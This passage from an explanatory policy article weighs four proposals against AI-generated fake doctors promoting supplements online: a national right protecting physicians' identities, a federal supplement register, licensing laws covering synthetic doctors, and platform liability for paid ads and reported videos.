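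The seller is usually easier to find than the person who made the video, because the seller has to ship a product and receive money. A regulator could order the product and ask the payment company who received the money. This wouldn't identify every affiliate, but it could remove the reason for making the videos.

### Four proposals

John Whyte of the American Medical Association wants the law to treat a physician's identity as a protected professional asset, according to The Next Web. A single national right could spare doctors from comparing state laws and might give platforms a clear duty to remove copies. The main objection is that it would protect only real doctors, so scammers could switch to invented ones if impersonation became riskier.

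The Council for Responsible Nutrition wants a mandatory federal register of supplements. Amazon and TikTok Shop could then refuse to sell unlisted products, and if the register named the company responsible for each product, investigators would know whom to contact about the powder. But the register would not cover advertisements, so a fake doctor could still advertise a registered powder. Sellers might also present the listing as government approval. FTC staff already warn companies in their guidance not to exaggerate what the FDA has done for their products.

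Sumter proposes stating explicitly that licensing laws cover synthetic doctors, either through official interpretation or through new laws like AB 489. This would settle whether an avatar's maker is claiming to be a physician. It would also cover fake doctors who sell nothing, which advertising law may not. The main objection, which Sumter acknowledges, is that the people it targets are often anonymous or abroad. Section 230 would also usually prevent a state from using such a law against the platform. Sumter hopes that banning the pretence would still make these channels less persuasive and less profitable, but some operators could stop calling their avatars doctors.

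The fourth option is to make platforms liable. They have the money, the payment records and the power to remove the video, so this would probably change behaviour more than the other three options. But a company that faces damages for every fake doctor it misses, and none for a real doctor it removes by mistake, may remove too much. Small platforms might stop hosting medical videos.

A narrower law could make platforms liable only for paid advertisements and for videos they keep online after a well-founded complaint. In the powder example, TikTok would have to ask the advertiser for the doctor's licence number, or remove the video once someone reported that the doctor did not exist. False complaints against real doctors would still be a problem, but the doctors could answer them by proving they are licensed.
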